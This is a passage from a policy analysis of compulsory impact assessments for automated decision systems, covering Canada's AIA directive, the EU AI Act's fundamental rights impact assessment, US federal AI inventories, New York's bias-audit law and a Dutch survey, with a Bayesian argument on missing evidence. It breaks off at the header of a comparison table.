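Some of the revisions closed serious gaps. The original directive set no deadline for releasing an AIA, and Bitar and colleagues warned that a department could delay publication until well into a system's life. It also didn't specify when departments should do peer reviews or require them to publish anything about the results. It left out internal services such as hiring, even though departments were already using automated tools to shortlist executives. The changes that followed the third review, announced in the Treasury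 Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, require departments to publish both the AIA and at least a summary of any peer review before launch, and extend the rules to decisions about federal employees.

Frequent revision also has drawbacks. At first the Secretariat had to review the directive every six months, but the amendments from the first review took more than 18 months. Bitar and colleagues complained that their team was nearly always working on a review, which left less time to help departments follow the existing rules. The 2023 version extended the interval to two years.

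The questionnaire has also grown, from 85 questions in an earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (51 on risk and 34 on mitigation) to 106 today. New questions can draw attention to harms that the old ones missed, but they also make scores harder to compare, because 45% on the earlier form doesn't measure quite the same thing as 45% on the current one. Both versions give an unknown answer the lowest score.

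The fourth review, which began in 2024, dealt more directly with compliance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set a goal to "increase and verify" compliance. The proposals would require a senior official, before each system's launch, to approve its AIA and send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system meets the rules. The Secretariat would monitor departments and publish an annual overview of their reports.

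The review also proposed a list of unacceptable uses, including police action based only on an AI prediction that someone will commit a crime. The list would remove some decisions from the scoring system. Under the existing rules, even a system that scores 100% can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would make departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overruled the system, and use those records to correct problems. This is the closest any version of the directive comes to measuring outcomes. For example, if officials overrule the grant software for one farmer in fifty nationally but one in five in Quebec, something is probably wrong with how the software handles applications in French. Departments would not have to publish the records.

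The proposals would also loosen some rules. Departments would no longer have to release the source code they own or make separate plans for system failure under this directive. The Secretariat said this was because other federal policies no longer require the release of code and already cover system failures.

At least part of the reform seems to have taken effect. The May 2026 tool page includes an instruction for departments to approve their AIAs and a reference to a second reporting duty, neither of which was in the 2023 text. *SCITUS* (2026), a study of how to fit an American risk framework to Canadian rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for older systems. Some departments may therefore have completed or updated AIAs since the last published counts.

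Openness about the wording of the rules doesn't show that they work. During the third review, outside groups asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to create a public register, strengthen oversight, make AIAs better and easier to find, and examine whether the existing requirements were effective, according to the Secretariat's summary. The register now exists. The signed summaries could help the Secretariat examine effectiveness, provided it checks a sample of them against the systems themselves. An official who wrongly decides that a system is exempt won't send a summary, so the Secretariat would also need to check some systems without one.

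## The fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU AI Act

The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is part of the AI Act, a law that binds every member state, whereas Canada's assessment rests on a cabinet committee's directive. Nobody has to do a FRIA until December 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet. But Article 27 of the Act already sets out who must do one, what it must contain and who will see it.

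### A deadline sixteen months later

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its rules on high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities. Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on 7 May 2026. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is usually called the AI Omnibus. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (Fazlioglu, *Rewriting the rules of AI*).

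The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. High-risk AI inside regulated products has until August 2028, but Article 27 doesn't cover those systems.

If a provider put a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, the date the first unit went on the market counts for every later unit of the same model. A bank that installs a credit-scoring product in 2029 therefore seems to need no FRIA if the provider first sold that product in 2027 and hasn't significantly changed its design since. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

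EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper from nine campaign groups, objects that this gives providers a reason to release systems before the deadline. How much it matters will depend on what regulators count as a significant change. AI products change often, so a strict reading would soon bring most of them under the rules, while a loose one could exempt some private lenders and insurers for many years.

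### Which deployers are covered

The first paragraph of *Article 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers two groups of deployers. One is public bodies and private firms that provide public services, such as a company that runs a hospital or social housing. They need a FRIA for every Annex III use except critical infrastructure, such as software that helps control a water supply.

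The other group is anyone, public or private, who uses AI to judge a person's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. The credit category excludes AI used to detect financial fraud.

Most private employers fall outside both groups. For example, a supermarket chain that uses AI to sift job applications doesn't have to do a FRIA, but a city government that uses the same software does, even though the system is high-risk in both cases.

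A provider can also conclude that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider's customers then don't need to do a FRIA. FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, has asked the Commission and national authorities to watch closely how providers use this exemption and to revise the rules if providers misuse it.

The Omnibus has made such monitoring harder for outsiders. Providers that use the filter must still enter the system in a public EU database, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell it. A national authority can ask for the full reasoning, but a researcher who wants to know how many FRIAs are missing because of the filter has no such right.

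### A city that ranks benefit claims

Suppose a city receives 10,000 claims for housing benefit a year. It buys software that ranks the claims by how likely they are to contain mistakes. Officials check the top tenth by hand, which takes five weeks, and pay the rest within a week.

Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. This software profiles claimants, because it makes its predictions from their earnings, addresses and family circumstances. The filter never applies to profiling, so the supplier can't rely on it by arguing that ranking only prepares for an official's decision. The city therefore needs a FRIA before it first uses the system.

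| What Article 27(1) requires | What the city writes |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Software ranks new claims, and officials check the top tenth before payment |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Every night for three years |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Claimants, their partners and children, and especially people with irregular earnings |
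| The specific risks of harm to them | Late payment, leading to rent arrears or eviction |
| How human oversight will work | Two trained officials can override the ranking |
| What it will do if the harm occurs, including governance and complaints | Emergency payments, a complaints line, and a manager who can switch the software off |

The row on risks takes the most work. The city must take into account the information that the provider supplies with a high-risk system, such as the system's accuracy and known risks. If the provider's manual gives error rates by age and sex but not by type of job, an official in a hurry could copy those figures into the form and do no further analysis.

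A more careful official tries the software on last year's claims, all of which colleagues have already checked. It flags 500 claims from the 2,000 claimants with irregular earnings, 300 of which were correct, and 500 from the other 8,000 claimants, 200 of which were correct. So 15% of people with irregular earnings would wait five weeks for no reason, compared with 2.5% of everyone else.

Article 27 doesn't expressly require this test. It also doesn't require the city to act on the result before launch, because the last item on the list concerns what the city will do if the harm occurs. Even if the city reported that people with irregular earnings are six times as likely to wait needlessly, the FRIA wouldn't stop it from promising them a complaints line and launching the software, although discrimination law might.

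The article also doesn't require the city to assess whether it needs the software. A DPIA must include that assessment, and the city will almost certainly need a DPIA because it is scoring people's finances automatically. Article 27 doesn't require the city to consult the regulator when a high risk remains, as the DPIA rules do.

### Borrowing from the DPIA

Article 26(9) is one of two provisions that connect the assessments. Under it, any deployer of a high-risk system who has to do a DPIA, including the supermarket chain, must use the provider's information about the system. This should help where a vendor's own privacy assessment is vague, because the AI Act obliges the provider to supply instructions that cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight. The instructions may still omit what a particular city needs to know, such as how the software treats seasonal workers.

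The other provision is Article 27(4), which the Omnibus rewrote. In the 2024 wording, still reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already meets some of the same obligations. The new wording lets the deployer refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This clarifies how to combine the two documents, which the 2024 wording left open, but removes nothing from the list of required contents.

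EDRi and its partners accept that this is reasonable where the DPIA covers the same issue. They worry that deployers will claim the DPIA covers everything and refer to it throughout instead of doing the FRIA. They also point out that most organisations concentrate on data security in their DPIAs, and that an AI system can affect people's rights without using their personal data.

Nearly half of the EU bodies' DPIAs lacked an adequate assessment of risks to people's rights, which supports the worry about content. If a deployer copies the risk section of such a DPIA, its FRIA will also fail to assess those risks adequately. Copying the description of the process is mostly harmless. The city's list of affected people needs more care, because a DPIA covers the people whose data the city uses, and a late payment may harm a claimant's child who isn't in the data.

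Article 27(2) also lets a deployer, in similar cases, rely on a FRIA it did earlier or on an assessment by the provider. This saves work when a city installs the same tool in a second office. Relying on an existing assessment is riskier if the provider writes one and sends it to 200 cities, because the harm depends on local facts, such as how many residents have irregular earnings and how quickly landlords evict.

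### Who sees the result

Once the city has finished, it must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, and send it the completed template. A country may waive this requirement where it has allowed a system onto the market without the usual checks for exceptional reasons, such as public security. The article sets no waiting period and doesn't oblige the authority to reply, so the city can start using the system as soon as it has sent the notice. This avoids long waits like those for the Canadian privacy commissioner's reviews, but nobody outside the city has to read the FRIA before the system starts affecting when families get their rent money.

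The FRIA has no fixed review date. The city must update the assessment if it *considers* that something on the list has changed or is out of date. If the supplier retrains the model in the second year and the share of flagged claims doubles, the duty to update depends on whether someone at the city notices the change and thinks it matters.

Part of the result becomes public. Article 49 requires public authorities to register their use of an Annex III system in the EU database before they start. Annex VIII lists the information they must enter, including summaries of the FRIA's findings and of any DPIA. The Omnibus did not change these entries. A tenants' group could therefore look up the city's software and read that people with irregular earnings face longer delays, if the city chose to include that in the summary.

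There are large gaps in what the public can see, and they cover some of the uses in which a mistake can do the most damage. Banks and insurers don't have to register their use of a system, so their FRIAs go only to the authority. Police, migration and border agencies register in a section that the public can't see, and their entries don't include a summary of the FRIA.

Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can see more, because the rewritten Article 77 lets them request documents from the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work. EDRi would have preferred a strong right to request documents directly from the deployer, and expects that going through the authority will cause delays. For FRIAs, any delay should be short, because the authority will already have the completed form.

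### The missing fine

Article 99(4) of the AI Act lists the breaches for which an organisation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The list includes the deployer's duties in Article 26 but not the FRIA in Article 27. The Omnibus added an item on cooperation between companies in the supply chain, but not the FRIA. Under the act as written, a bank that ignores the provider's information when it writes a DPIA risks a larger fine than a bank that never does a FRIA.

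Skipping the FRIA may lead to a penalty. The amended Article 99(1) requires each country to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for *any* infringement of the act, and these may include warnings as well as fines. National law will therefore decide the penalty for a missing FRIA, which could differ between Spain and Sweden. Each country also decides how far it can fine its own public bodies, which make up much of the group Article 27 covers, so the city's managers might face nothing worse than a warning.

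The Omnibus creates one exception, for certain systems that only the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, supervises. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can impose the higher fines for breaches of any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. But it supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group. A city that buys its software therefore remains under national supervision.

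The GDPR is clearer, since it sets a maximum fine of €10 million or 2% of turnover for breaches of the DPIA rules. Spain's regulator has already fined the airport operator Aena under those rules. If managers give more attention to duties that carry a known fine, they may assign staff to the DPIA first and leave the FRIA whatever time remains, much as access requests took staff time away from PIAs in some Canadian departments.

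### The draft template

Article 27(5) requires the AI Office to write a questionnaire for FRIAs. A draft came out on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft follows the order of Article 27(1), and FRA contributed to it. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers need a FRIA, when they must do it and how their duty relates to the provider's. Anyone may comment until 15 January 2027. The final questionnaire will also be available as an online tool.

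There are no final guidelines on FRIAs yet. The Omnibus requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26 and several other articles, but not Article 27. For now, the explanatory notice is the main official help, and it could still change.

Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, a change from privacy practice, where organisations often devise their own methods. If every city answers the same questions, regulators can compare one benefits system with another, and researchers can score many FRIAs on the same scale.

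A common form also leads its users to overlook whatever it omits, as Johnson and Heidari's classroom test suggested. If the final template doesn't prompt deployers to consider people with irregular earnings, few cities will include them in their tests.

The AI Office has also sought deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, and they have until 4 December 2026 to express interest. It may choose among them to balance uses, sizes and countries. That would help, but the participants will still be volunteers, and an organisation that offers to test a form a year before it has to is probably more careful than average. The trial should show which questions confuse people. It could also show whether using the form leads to changes in systems, if the AI Office recorded each design before and after and asked the engineers why it changed.

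### Trials and tools before the duty applies

Some organisations haven't waited for the official form. In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues combined a questionnaire with a risk matrix and tested the method on a use case called LoanLens. Seven of the ten authors work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the other three are at universities. The trial is useful because banks are among the few private firms that will need FRIAs. But, as in most early tests of privacy assessments, the inventors tested their own method, and on a single case. A lender with no interest in the subject might fill in the same questionnaire much less carefully.

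Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, has released a free desktop program to make FRIAs more practical, which rates each affected right on four risk indicators (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Separate ratings avoid a weakness of Canada's questionnaire, whose single total can hide a serious harm. The city's form, for example, could show a low risk to privacy and a high risk of discrimination.

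DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the two assessments in one document. A city using it would describe its software once, work out which assessments it needs, and then complete them. The template is 64 pages long, and the DPIA starts on page 20. A large city with a legal department could manage that, but a small town's privacy officer, who may also be the archivist, might be tempted to copy answers to get through a form this long.

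Public authorities can also use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the civil society group ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. It divides the work into five phases. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) gives separate advice to researchers in EU-funded projects. The Commission's research department published it with a warning that it is not official EU guidance.

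This activity shows that people can design and complete a FRIA. But like the early FRIAs that some privacy professionals described, it is little evidence of what deployers will do once FRIAs are compulsory.

The tools are also not entirely independent of one another. Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, set out the elements of a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). According to DigiMed's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025), FRA then invited him to a meeting in October 2024, where he spoke mainly about the template's design, and FRA later contributed to the Commission's draft. If the official form resembles his model, that may reflect his influence more than independent agreement.

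FRA began its own study in January 2024 to provide evidence from practice on how to assess high-risk AI in relation to fundamental rights, and published its recommendations in 2025. Besides a narrow filter, FRA wants authorities to interpret the definition of AI broadly, because even fairly simple systems can discriminate. It also calls for clear and consistent guidance on FRIAs.

The first two recommendations concern uptake. If the city's supplier replaced its model with a simpler scoring formula and argued that the formula wasn't AI, the families at the top of the ranking would still wait five weeks, but no one would have to do a FRIA. The call for guidance concerns quality, and the Commission's draft notice partly answers it. None of the three recommendations would by itself make a deployer change a system.

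### Participation and the case for lighter duties

Human rights bodies and campaign groups want more outsiders involved. In April 2025, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked the Commission to consult the public meaningfully while it developed the template. The Commission has now opened a consultation, but on a finished draft. EDRi wants the FRIA to examine power imbalances, access to services and whether people can challenge a decision.

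Article 27 doesn't require deployers to consult anyone. A recital, part of the act's non-binding introduction, suggests that they could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The city might learn more from an hour with a tenants' group than from filling in another page of the form. For example, a cleaner on a zero-hours contract could explain that her payslips never match her claim because her employer pays a month late, a pattern the software wrongly flags as an error.

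Hardly any of the EU bodies' DPIAs recorded consulting representatives of the people affected, which suggests that a loosely worded duty to consult would achieve little. A stricter rule might require the city to meet at least one affected group and attach the group's comments. It would cost more, and some groups would be hard to find or might not speak for the people concerned. Mantelero stressed at the FRA meeting that the assessment should be based on expertise. This is compatible with consultation, since a specialist can run the assessment and still ask the cleaner about her payslips.

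Businesses have a reasonable case for lighter duties. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that industry groups complained about overlapping and possibly conflicting obligations. Smaller companies mostly asked for guidance, tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. When a city has to describe the same software in a DPIA, a FRIA and a database entry, its staff have less time to test the software on last year's claims.

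The savings from easing FRIAs are unclear. The Commission estimated that its proposed changes to the AI Act could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Niestadt attributes €222.75 million of this to weaker rules on staff training in AI, up to €204 million to the delay, and €2.5 million to concessions for medium-sized companies. That leaves about €250,000 for everything else. Part of the saving from the delay presumably comes from FRIAs that nobody has to do before December 2027, but the breakdown doesn't list that part separately. The Commission did no separate impact assessment of the proposal because it considered the changes technical.

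The largest saving might also affect the quality of FRIAs. The original act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. EDRi argues that this could weaken FRIAs, which is plausible, because an official who doesn't know that error rates can differ between groups won't think to look for a difference. But the old duty might have achieved little, since one training course doesn't teach someone to test a model.

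Campaigners and businesses disagree less about the city's form than they appear to. EDRi accepts cross-references that avoid real duplication, and a company that wants to describe its software only once has no obvious reason to object to a separate question about discrimination. The final template could let deployers copy the description of the process from the DPIA but require them to write a new section on harm. The Omnibus requires the template to allow cross-references "where relevant", so the AI Office could make that distinction.

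## Compulsory AI assessments in the United States and the Netherlands

American federal agencies have already faced two deadlines for assessing their riskiest AI, while European deployers have until December 2027 to do their assessments. The agencies must also publish inventories of the AI they use, identifying the riskier systems and reporting whether each has had an impact assessment. New York City imposes a narrower duty on employers that use hiring software. Those employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so it provides evidence of how they behave when they have that choice.

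### Two memoranda from the White House budget office

The first federal requirement for AI impact assessments came from OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 memorandum known as M-24-10. It set minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had to write an impact assessment covering the system's intended use, risks and data quality. They also had to test the system and get an independent evaluation. Agencies had to stop using any system that didn't have these safeguards by 1 December 2024, unless they had an extension or a waiver.

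The Trump administration replaced this memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum kept the impact assessment and applied it to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must finish the assessment before it deploys the system. The assessment must compare the expected benefits with the existing process, judge whether the data suits the purpose, and describe the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It must also cover costs and set dates for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

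*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the change as a move from a precautionary approach to a trade-off between benefits and risks. The new memorandum also dropped the requirement to let people opt out and exempted pilots of limited scale and duration. But it kept the old memorandum's strongest requirement, that agencies stop using any high-impact AI that lacks the safeguards, and gave them a year, until 3 April 2026, to put the safeguards in place. Few PIA rules require agencies to stop using a system that doesn't comply.

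### How many uses had an assessment

The government's own figures for the two years are hard to compare.

| | December 2024 | 2025 inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier uses reported | 227 | 445 |
| Impact assessment | Complete for more than 80% | Complete for 37, in progress for 91, not stated for 317 |
| Extensions | 206 | Question removed |

The first column comes from two official pages, the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* and a post in *AI in Action* by Martorana (2025), the government's chief information officer. The 2025 counts of assessments come from the website *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, where AI Analytics recalculated them from OMB's data file.

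In 2024, agencies had assessed most of the riskier uses but also had 206 extensions. These figures are consistent, because an agency needed an extension if it lacked any one of the safeguards. If the 80% refers to the 227 uses, at most 45 had no impact assessment, so most of the uses with extensions had one but lacked another safeguard. Independent evaluation was among the safeguards for which agencies most often wanted more time. The share of riskier uses with an extension is uncertain because agencies kept adding entries. By 23 January 2025 the number of riskier uses had risen to 351, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*.

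The share of high-impact uses with completed assessments fell to 8% in 2025, probably mostly because of the reporting rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to answer the assessment question only for uses in full operation, and many of the 445 high-impact uses were still pilots or in development. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, had 215 high-impact uses in the inventory but later reported only 90 in operation. Agencies answered the question for 128 uses and reported completed assessments for 37 of them, or 29%.

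That is still low, and the agencies left out much of what they were required to report. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the American think tank Brookings, found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked at least some of the required information on safeguards. An agency may have done an assessment and left the entry blank, but outsiders can't count it. The agencies also filled in these inventories before the April deadline, when they still had time to finish.

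FedScoop followed up with 28 agencies in April for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its operational high-impact uses, a large improvement if the answers are accurate. The Labor Department said it had met every requirement for its single high-impact use. But the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, which together held 171 of the 445 high-impact uses, had posted no update. Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months late.

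So the inventories measure uptake in roughly the same way as the old PIA counts. Agencies report on themselves, and their answers don't establish whether an assessment came before launch. By 2008, several years after PIAs became compulsory, agencies reported them for 92% of the systems that needed one. The AI requirement is newer, so its lower figures may partly reflect a slow start, but agencies had known since March 2024 that they would have to assess these systems.

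*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) compares the questions in successive inventories and reports that the one about extensions was removed in 2025. Researchers therefore can't use the inventories to find out whether agencies had finished their safeguards when the 206 extensions ended. The same revision dropped a question about how agencies notify people that they are dealing with AI.

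### Avoiding the label

An agency doesn't have to assess a system if it decides that the system isn't high-impact. Suppose software ranks disability claims by how likely they are to fail, and an official looks at the ranking before deciding each claim. The agency could say that the official's reading of the file, not the ranking, is the principal basis for the decision. The memorandum says that AI can be high-impact even with human oversight, but this doesn't settle how much weight the official gives the ranking.

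Agencies have used this argument often. The 2025 inventory lists 110 AI uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that agencies have determined are not. Wirtschafter, the Brookings researcher who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies relied on the "principal basis" wording, which she considers extremely narrow (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

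Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight other uses gained such a label. This comparison is better evidence than the totals because it follows the same systems. It suggests that agencies kept most labels after the change of administration, but it can't show whether the 32 downgrades were wrong. Brookings and Langevin disagree about whether the "principal basis" test was new in 2025.

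Agencies differ greatly in how often they label AI uses high-impact. Veterans Affairs applied the label to 215 of its 367 uses, while Health and Human Services applied it to two of its 447. Research projects may explain some of that gap, but a department with a public health mission probably has more than two systems that matter to someone's health or benefits.

Some agencies downgraded AI uses just as the safeguards fell due. In April the Energy Department downgraded its two operational high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency downgraded a records system. Those changes are easy to defend, since an office assistant rarely decides anything about a member of the public. Customs and Border Protection's downgrade of a mobile identity tool for travellers is harder to understand. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory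 raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the agency gave no reason for the change and erased the safeguard answers it had already published.

Formal waivers seem rare by comparison. A chief AI officer may waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew it every year. Two of the four agencies whose plans Langevin examined said they expected to need no waivers, and the other two didn't disclose any. FedScoop identified one waiver in use in April, at the Energy Department, which had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos, although the tool wasn't classed as high-impact. The number of waivers is a poor guide to how often agencies avoid the safeguards, because there are 110 determinations that a use falls outside the rules and hardly any visible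 waivers.

Two later changes could widen the gap. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). Yet ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, had classified its own résumé-screening tool as high-impact. A new Homeland Security directive also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so it shouldn't cancel the OMB duty, but critics told Wilkinson that an official could easily write a justification.

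PIAs have the same weakness. American agencies exempted 1,503 systems from PIAs in 2008, and some EU bodies' projects stayed just below the threshold for a DPIA. But the AI inventories now name each system, so a journalist can notice when one loses its label. Readers had no way to check OMB's old PIA totals.

### Retired tools and unseen assessments

The rule to stop using non-compliant AI should have made the assessments' influence easier to see, and agencies did stop using several systems around the deadline. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not comply. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development. By July, ICE had retired the résumé tool, which it had introduced only in January. It had also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond.

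None of these agencies has publicly said that it retired a tool because of an impact assessment. ICE may have retired the Hurricane Score because an assessor found it unfair, because it predicted badly, or because officers no longer needed it. Wirtschafter guessed that it hadn't helped ICE as intended. Even if the deadline caused some of the retirements, an agency might have dropped a tool to avoid writing the assessment, so the retirement would have resulted from the requirement rather than from anything an assessment found.

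Changes in how a system is recorded also complicate the count. ICE had listed a number-plate reader as operational since September 2025, then moved it back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it from the safeguards. It also deleted its answers about the safeguards, which had all been "in progress". The inventory doesn't show whether officers now use the reader less.

Agencies don't have to publish these assessments, so researchers know less about their quality than about the quality of PIAs. The 2025 inventory has a field for a link to the system's PIA, but it records only whether an AI impact assessment exists. Agencies must also describe the potential impacts of operational high-impact uses and how they identified them, so readers get a short account of the risks without the analysis behind it. A study like the EDPS review of 79 DPIAs would be possible only if OMB, a court or Congress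 obtained the documents. Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025.

There is almost no evidence on outcomes. Agencies must monitor high-impact AI for harm, but the inventory records whether they have a process for this, not what they found. Data on appeals could help, because a system whose decisions are often overturned on appeal is probably making mistakes. By AI Analytics' count, agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. Many of the others were not yet in operation, but the inventory contains no figures on appeals even for the 16.

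### New York's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, requires a bias audit rather than an impact assessment. It covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer's main duties are to have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

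The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each group's rate by the highest one. Suppose a tool passes 80 of 200 men and 56 of 200 women to the interview stage. The rates are 40% and 28%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.70. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, but none of the three duties requires the employer to fix a tool with a bad ratio. An impact assessment would also cover the tool's purpose, the data it uses, whom else it might harm and what the employer will do about any harm.

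*Null Compliance* (2024) tested uptake from a job applicant's point of view. Its 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). These percentages are not compliance rates, because the law leaves employers a lot of discretion to decide whether their software is covered, for example by judging how much it influences a decision. An employer with no posted audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may not use such a tool at all. The share of covered employers that had posted an audit would be 5% if the law covered all 391, and 100% if it covered only the 18 with audits.

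The missing audits may also be a biased sample, because an employer that gets a bad result has a reason to reconsider whether the law applies. For applicants, the legal distinction makes little difference. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary from one of the organisations behind the study, concluded that it is unrealistic to expect job seekers to find these documents, let alone use them.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, later checked how the city enforced the law. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. Some of these may not be breaches, because the auditors couldn't always know whether a tool was covered either, and one company may account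 for several instances. Still, a regulator's low count of breaches can reflect how it looks for them. The department has since promised more active enforcement.

This evidence concerns uptake and enforcement. The audits measure selection rates, which is more than most PIAs offer on a system's effects, but they don't show whether employers changed their tools or whether fewer people were unfairly denied jobs. To find out, researchers could follow the same tools through successive annual audits, although the trend would look better than it was if employers dropped out after a bad year.

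### A Dutch survey from before the AI Act's duties

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government organisations which AI systems they had and whether they had assessed the risks. They had not done so for many of the systems. The survey again measures uptake, and it relies on what the organisations reported.

The Dutch Court of Audit's survey is weaker evidence about compulsory assessment than the American inventories, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not apply yet. An organisation that had not assessed a system's risks was not necessarily breaking any rule, though the GDPR would have required a DPIA for some of these systems. The survey could become more valuable if the Court of Audit asks the same organisations the same questions once FRIAs are compulsory, because it could then compare uptake before and after. The American PIA figures and Canada's published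 AI assessments do not allow this comparison, because neither has a baseline from before the duty began.

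## Whether the privacy record carries over to AI assessments

The simplest forecast is that compulsory AI assessments probably won't protect people, because they are much like PIAs, and hardly anyone has shown that PIAs protect people.

That forecast treats a lack of studies as a sign that PIAs fail, which is mostly a mistake. It also assumes that AI assessments will share the weaknesses of PIAs, which is reasonable for some weaknesses but not others.

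### Missing evidence and evidence of failure

Suppose a minister initially thinks there is a 50% chance that assessments work. A sound study would detect a real effect 80% of the time and would never report an effect that doesn't exist. The minister hasn't heard of any positive results. How much more sceptical should that make her?

The answer depends on the chance that someone did such a study and published it, called *s* here. If assessments work, the chance of a published positive result is 0.8*s*, so the chance of hearing nothing is 1 − 0.8*s*. If they don't work, she is certain to hear nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

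*probability that assessments work = (1 − 0.8s) ÷ (2 − 0.8s)*

If *s* is 5%, for example, the sum is 0.96 ÷ 1.96, or 49%.

| Chance that someone did and published a sound study | Probability that assessments work, after no positive result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 80% | 26% |

Research on PIAs is much closer to the top row than the bottom. Iwaya and colleagues found no controlled study, cohort study or randomised trial in their scoping review, so the minister has heard nothing mainly because hardly anyone has looked. Hearing nothing should therefore barely change her estimate, wherever it started. With *s* at 5%, someone who began at 20% would end at 19%, and someone who began at 80% would end at 79%.

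A sound study that found no effect would be far more informative. It would lower the minister's estimate of the chance of a real effect from 50% to 17%, because a study this good misses one only one time in five. Nobody has published such a study of PIAs either.

The calculation is crude, since assessments probably work in some organisations and not in others. It also leaves out weaknesses that people have observed directly. García Sánchez, for instance, reviewed DPIAs from EU bodies and found evidence of poor quality. A forecast should rest on findings like this and give almost no weight to the lack of trials.

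### The four assessments side by side

PIA rules differ between countries, so the table uses the American federal version, which has the best official figures.

| | PIA (US agencies) | DPIA (GDPR) | AIA (Canada) | FRIA (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
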